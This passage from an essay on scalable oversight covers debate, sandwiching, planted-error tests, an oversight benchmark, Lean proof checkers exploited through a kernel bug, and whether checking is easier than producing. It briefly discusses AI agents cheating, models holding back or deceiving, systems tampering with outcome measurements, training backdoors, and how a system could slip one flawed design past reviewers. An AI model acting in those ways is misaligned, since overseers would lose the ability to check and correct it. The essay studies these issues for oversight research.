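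Three of the Qwen models could form a small chain, with the 4B model overseeing the 35B and the 35B overseeing the 122B. Debate improved the judge's verdicts at the second step but had no effect at the first. Developers could identify steps where debate won't help in advance by measuring whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. To compare the critic with the judge, they need answers they already know to be right or wrong, and these become harder to obtain with every step up the chain.

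## Testing the method when no human expert knows more than the system

Sandwiching works only while some people know more than the system. Cotra pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3 could give better advice than some people but not everyone, so experts could still check its advice. By late 2026, no expert knows more than the most capable systems about some kinds of work.

### Where experts still know more

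Mathematics has changed the most. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. No expert had proved it before, so nobody could have graded his proof against a known one. A month earlier, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers at once. People still catch mistakes in such work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, notes that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of those papers.

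A model can be better than every mathematician at finding proofs but worse than some of them at spotting errors. Alignment research looks similar. The Claude agents that searched for weak-to-strong methods got much further than two researchers had, but the researchers could still recognise when the agents cheated. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes current models' misbehaviour mainly to how training grades tasks that are hard to check. People can make that diagnosis only because they can still see what is wrong with some of the work when they check it afterwards.

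In fuzzy subjects such as health advice or tax law, it is hard even to tell when a model has overtaken the experts. A computer can confirm a proof that no person could have found, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a tax opinion is better than any lawyer's. A model that had overtaken the best lawyers would disagree with them on some questions, but so would a worse model. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike as saying that "our models aren't really superhuman yet". That may still be true of most fuzzy work, but it is out of date for proving theorems.

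### Comparing assisted novices with assisted experts

Cotra offered three ideas for testing a method once a model surpasses every expert, for example by picking stocks better than the best hedge fund analysts. She said she was very unsure about these ideas.

One idea is to give financial analysts and people with no financial training the same AI assistants, the same carefully worded questions and the same ways of splitting a problem into parts. Each group then trains its own copy of the model. If the assistance works as intended, the overseers' expertise should hardly matter, and the two copies should behave alike.

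Suppose each question has two possible answers and the copies disagree on a share d of them. Exactly one copy is wrong each time they disagree. If both are wrong together on a further share w, then

average error rate of the two copies = w + d/2

The researchers can observe how often the copies disagree (d) but not how often they are wrong (w). If the copies disagree on 10% of questions, their average error rate is at least 5%, so the researchers know there is a problem. If the copies never disagree, the error rate could be anything.

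Perfect agreement between two copies of a system can be a worse sign than partial agreement. If each copy gets 10% of questions wrong, independently of the other, they agree on 82% of questions, and about 99% of the answers they agree on are right. If both get the same 10% wrong, they always agree, but only 90% of their answers are right.

Shared errors are likely here because both groups rely on the same assistants. If an assistant persuades both analysts and novices of the same mistake, both copies will learn it. Researchers could expose some of these mistakes by giving each group assistants from a different developer. They would still miss biases that nearly all people have, and errors that models from different developers learned from the same books and websites.

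### Waiting for the outcome

Cotra also suggested using hindsight, since people usually find it easier to recognise a good result than to produce one, especially after some time has passed. Researchers would train one copy of the model on feedback from assisted analysts and a second copy on which stocks went up over a year. If the second copy does much better, the analysts' feedback has left some of the model's ability unused.

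Here the answers come from the market, so the comparison can reveal a bias that all the judges share. But the test needs a lot of data. If one copy is right about 55% of stocks and the other about 53%, it takes roughly 5,000 independent predictions from each to rule out luck, and stocks that rise and fall together are not independent. Old share prices would supply the data immediately, but a model trained on that year's financial news may recall what happened instead of predicting it. Predicting future prices avoids this problem, but each round takes a year, so a team that wants to revise its method ten times needs ten years. In other subjects, we may never learn whether the model was right. For example, a patient who recovers after following its advice might have recovered anyway.

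Cotra thought it was reasonable to test a method against outcomes during development, but found it "scary" to rely on them entirely for training superhuman models. A strong enough system could tamper with the measurements, and researchers who had always relied on outcomes would have had no practice at supervising without them. A stock-picking system could look successful even without tampering, because if enough investors follow its recommendations, those stocks will rise for that reason alone.

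### Looking inside the model

Her most speculative idea was to inspect the model's internal workings. Researchers could practise on AlphaGo Zero by building tools that let professional players learn something new about Go from the program's internals. The players could test what they had learned by using it in games. Analysts might later use similar tools to judge whether a stock-picking model was really trying to pick the best stocks.

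Go is well suited to developing such tools because the score shows whether an insight was real. But researchers would learn little from it about detecting a system that holds back, because AlphaGo Zero's training rewarded only winning. The deception detector that Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested had a similar problem. It worked on deliberate deception but not on models that RLHF had made misleading.

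Leike describes a narrower measurement in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a December 2022 essay about OpenAI's plans. Researchers train a model on labelled examples to tell flawed answers from sound ones, and separately ask it to write critiques of the same answers. If the trained classifier detects flaws that the critiques leave out, the model has knowledge that it doesn't report. Leike argues that a model could hardly hide such knowledge from the classifier, because this training can pick up any simple pattern in the model's internal activity. OpenAI found a surprisingly small gap between the flaws the classifier detected and those the critiques mentioned, though the gap did not shrink as models got larger. The method requires labelled flaws, so it can't reveal whether a model fails to report kinds of flaw that no person knows about.

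### Planting errors

Researchers can also create known errors by damaging good work. Leike proposed making a model's answers better or worse, then measuring how accurately people can tell the versions apart and how long they take. If researchers keep the people and the model the same and change only the assistance, they can find out which kind of help improves the overseer's judgement. They don't need to be able to produce the original work, since a person can reverse a sign in a correct proof that they couldn't have written.

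Planted errors also give an estimate of how many real ones the overseers miss. Suppose researchers plant 40 errors in a long tax plan, and the overseers find 30 of them, along with 12 errors that the system made itself. They caught 75% of the planted errors. If the system's own errors are equally easy to find, it made about

12 / 0.75 = 16

so four remain. But if the overseers catch only 20% of the system's own errors, it made about 60, and 48 remain. The test can't distinguish these cases, because people plant errors they can think of, while training may already have removed the errors that overseers notice. Leike gives an example of one that few people would think to plant. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can put a hidden backdoor into a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the training code.

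Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use known errors to compare oversight methods. They have an AI argue for the right answer in one run and, on instruction, for a wrong answer in another. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the right answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and p₂ the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing the AI argue for that. The method's score is

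ln p₁ − ln p₂

With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29, and any positive score means that telling the truth is rewarded more than lying. A judge who believes everything scores zero. The same judge would be more than 90% accurate by the ordinary measure, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer that often when it was free to choose.

In a small trial on 100 school mathematics problems, only the AI had a calculator. Debate scored highest, while consultancy scored lower than having the judge answer without the AI. The models are now old. The measure also assumes that a model told to mislead does so as effectively as one with its own reasons to mislead. It requires questions with known answers, though these could come from a subject in which experts still know more than the system.

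### A checker that nobody can talk round

A proof checker is the clearest case of a weak checker that can check the work of a much stronger author. It is a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic. The author has to write the proof in a formal language, such as Lean. The program could never find a difficult proof itself, but a confident tone or a clever appeal has no effect on it.

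Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Some mathematicians now wait for software to check their proofs before announcing results. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported that Tristan Buckmaster had held back a result about fluid flow because its check in Lean was not finished.

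Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to get through it. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified it after a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
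2. The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers written by different people.

Programs can quickly do almost everything on this list after the first item. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged a run in which nanoda, a checker written independently of Lean's own, accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

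An author may get an invalid proof accepted by exploiting a bug in the checker. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it although it was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited a mistake in Lean's checker, and that a slightly outdated version of nanoda, another checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated mistake. Using two checkers therefore helps less than it seems if an author can look for faults in both.

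De Moura, who created Lean, describes the response in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), which was to add several more checkers to Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Lean's official checker verified that proof. Another checker, con-ron, is a version of con-leche in a different programming language, so a fault in one language's compiler is unlikely to affect both. The Riemann proof passed both checkers. People can use a stronger system to improve overseers of this kind because they don't have to trust that system's claims about the result.

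### What people still have to read

No program can confirm that a formal statement means what people intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that people had to read little more than twenty lines for Alpöge's proof. Small details in those lines still matter. For example, two of the lines about related functions use a strict inequality, which excludes exceptions that would otherwise make the statement false.

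Other statements are much longer. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. A recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library that AI also wrote. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions. The best evidence that they were right was that the system had completed the proof, so people were relying on the system's success to judge whether it had proved the right statement.

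Readers can also assume that a check covers more than it does. OpenAI's papers included 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that when AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. Lean's check establishes the formal theorem, but readers can't infer from it that the written argument is sound.

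People may also have to accept a result before they understand it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft explanation for mathematicians. Two days after the announcement, it was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Some practical work can take this form. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud computing business uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for writing access rules. The proofs are about a model of Cedar, so the company also tests whether the model behaves the same way as the software its customers use.

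A program checking tax advice could prove that a return applies the official rates and thresholds correctly, but not that the client described the facts accurately, that a court would accept the arrangement, or that the client would be comfortable with the risk. Even for ordinary software, stating exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it. Formal checking therefore covers much of mathematics and a growing part of programming, but only small parts of the hard-to-specify work for which people most need scalable oversight.

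### Whether checking is easier than producing

When no formal proof is possible, people need another way to check work they could not have produced. Leike argues in his 2022 essay that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life, though he acknowledges that it is harder for some tasks. Wei gives further examples of easier evaluation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*.

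| Task | What is easier | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Checking | A few simple rules settle whether a solution is right |
| A website like Instagram | Checking | Anyone can try whether it works |
| A smartphone | Checking | Buyers can compare models and read reviews |
| A signature | Producing | The owner writes it in a second, but a judge has to rule out forgery |
| A nutritional supplement | Producing something that sells | Buyers can't measure what it contains or whether it helps |

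Leike's most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together spend about 12. In an experiment, two committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right. But the reviewers clearly detected some difference between the papers, with about one eightieth of the effort it took to write them.

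He adds that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than producing it, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked.

Wentworth thinks the belief that checking is generally easier than solving comes from a biased selection of problems. Computer scientists believe it holds for problems in NP, but NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops, which anyone can do even though no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he identifies this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, who thinks checking is easy enough for people to delegate work safely. As evidence, Wentworth points to household goods, many of which have flaws that their buyers never noticed.

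One reader replied that unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator don't matter to the argument unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. Someone who wants a program that stops can likewise reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for another. That works with an honest author, but a hostile one would look for a program that seems certain to stop but doesn't.

The best answer to the problem of hostile authors is that a second AI can point out the trick. Leike makes this argument in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying that confirming a reported bug is much easier than finding it. Some evidence comes from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. A defender of the principle looked at some entries and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. A critic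 answered that juries often reach wrong verdicts even after a lawyer has pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. Debate also assumes that people can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out, and this assumption fails for obfuscated arguments.

Even if evaluating automated alignment research takes somewhat less effort than doing it, the difference may not be large enough to matter. *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner's recent blog* makes this distinction and also argues that separating bad papers from all the others is not enough.

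How much is enough depends on what a missed flaw would cost. Wentworth's side of the discussion argued that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing an error meant a death sentence. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write them either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. If reviewers catch each attempt at fraud 30% of the time, independently, someone who tries ten times is caught at least once with probability

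1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

That is a good deterrent for an author who has to keep submitting work and loses everything when caught. But a system that needs only one flawed design approved, and could not be stopped afterwards, would succeed 70% of the time.
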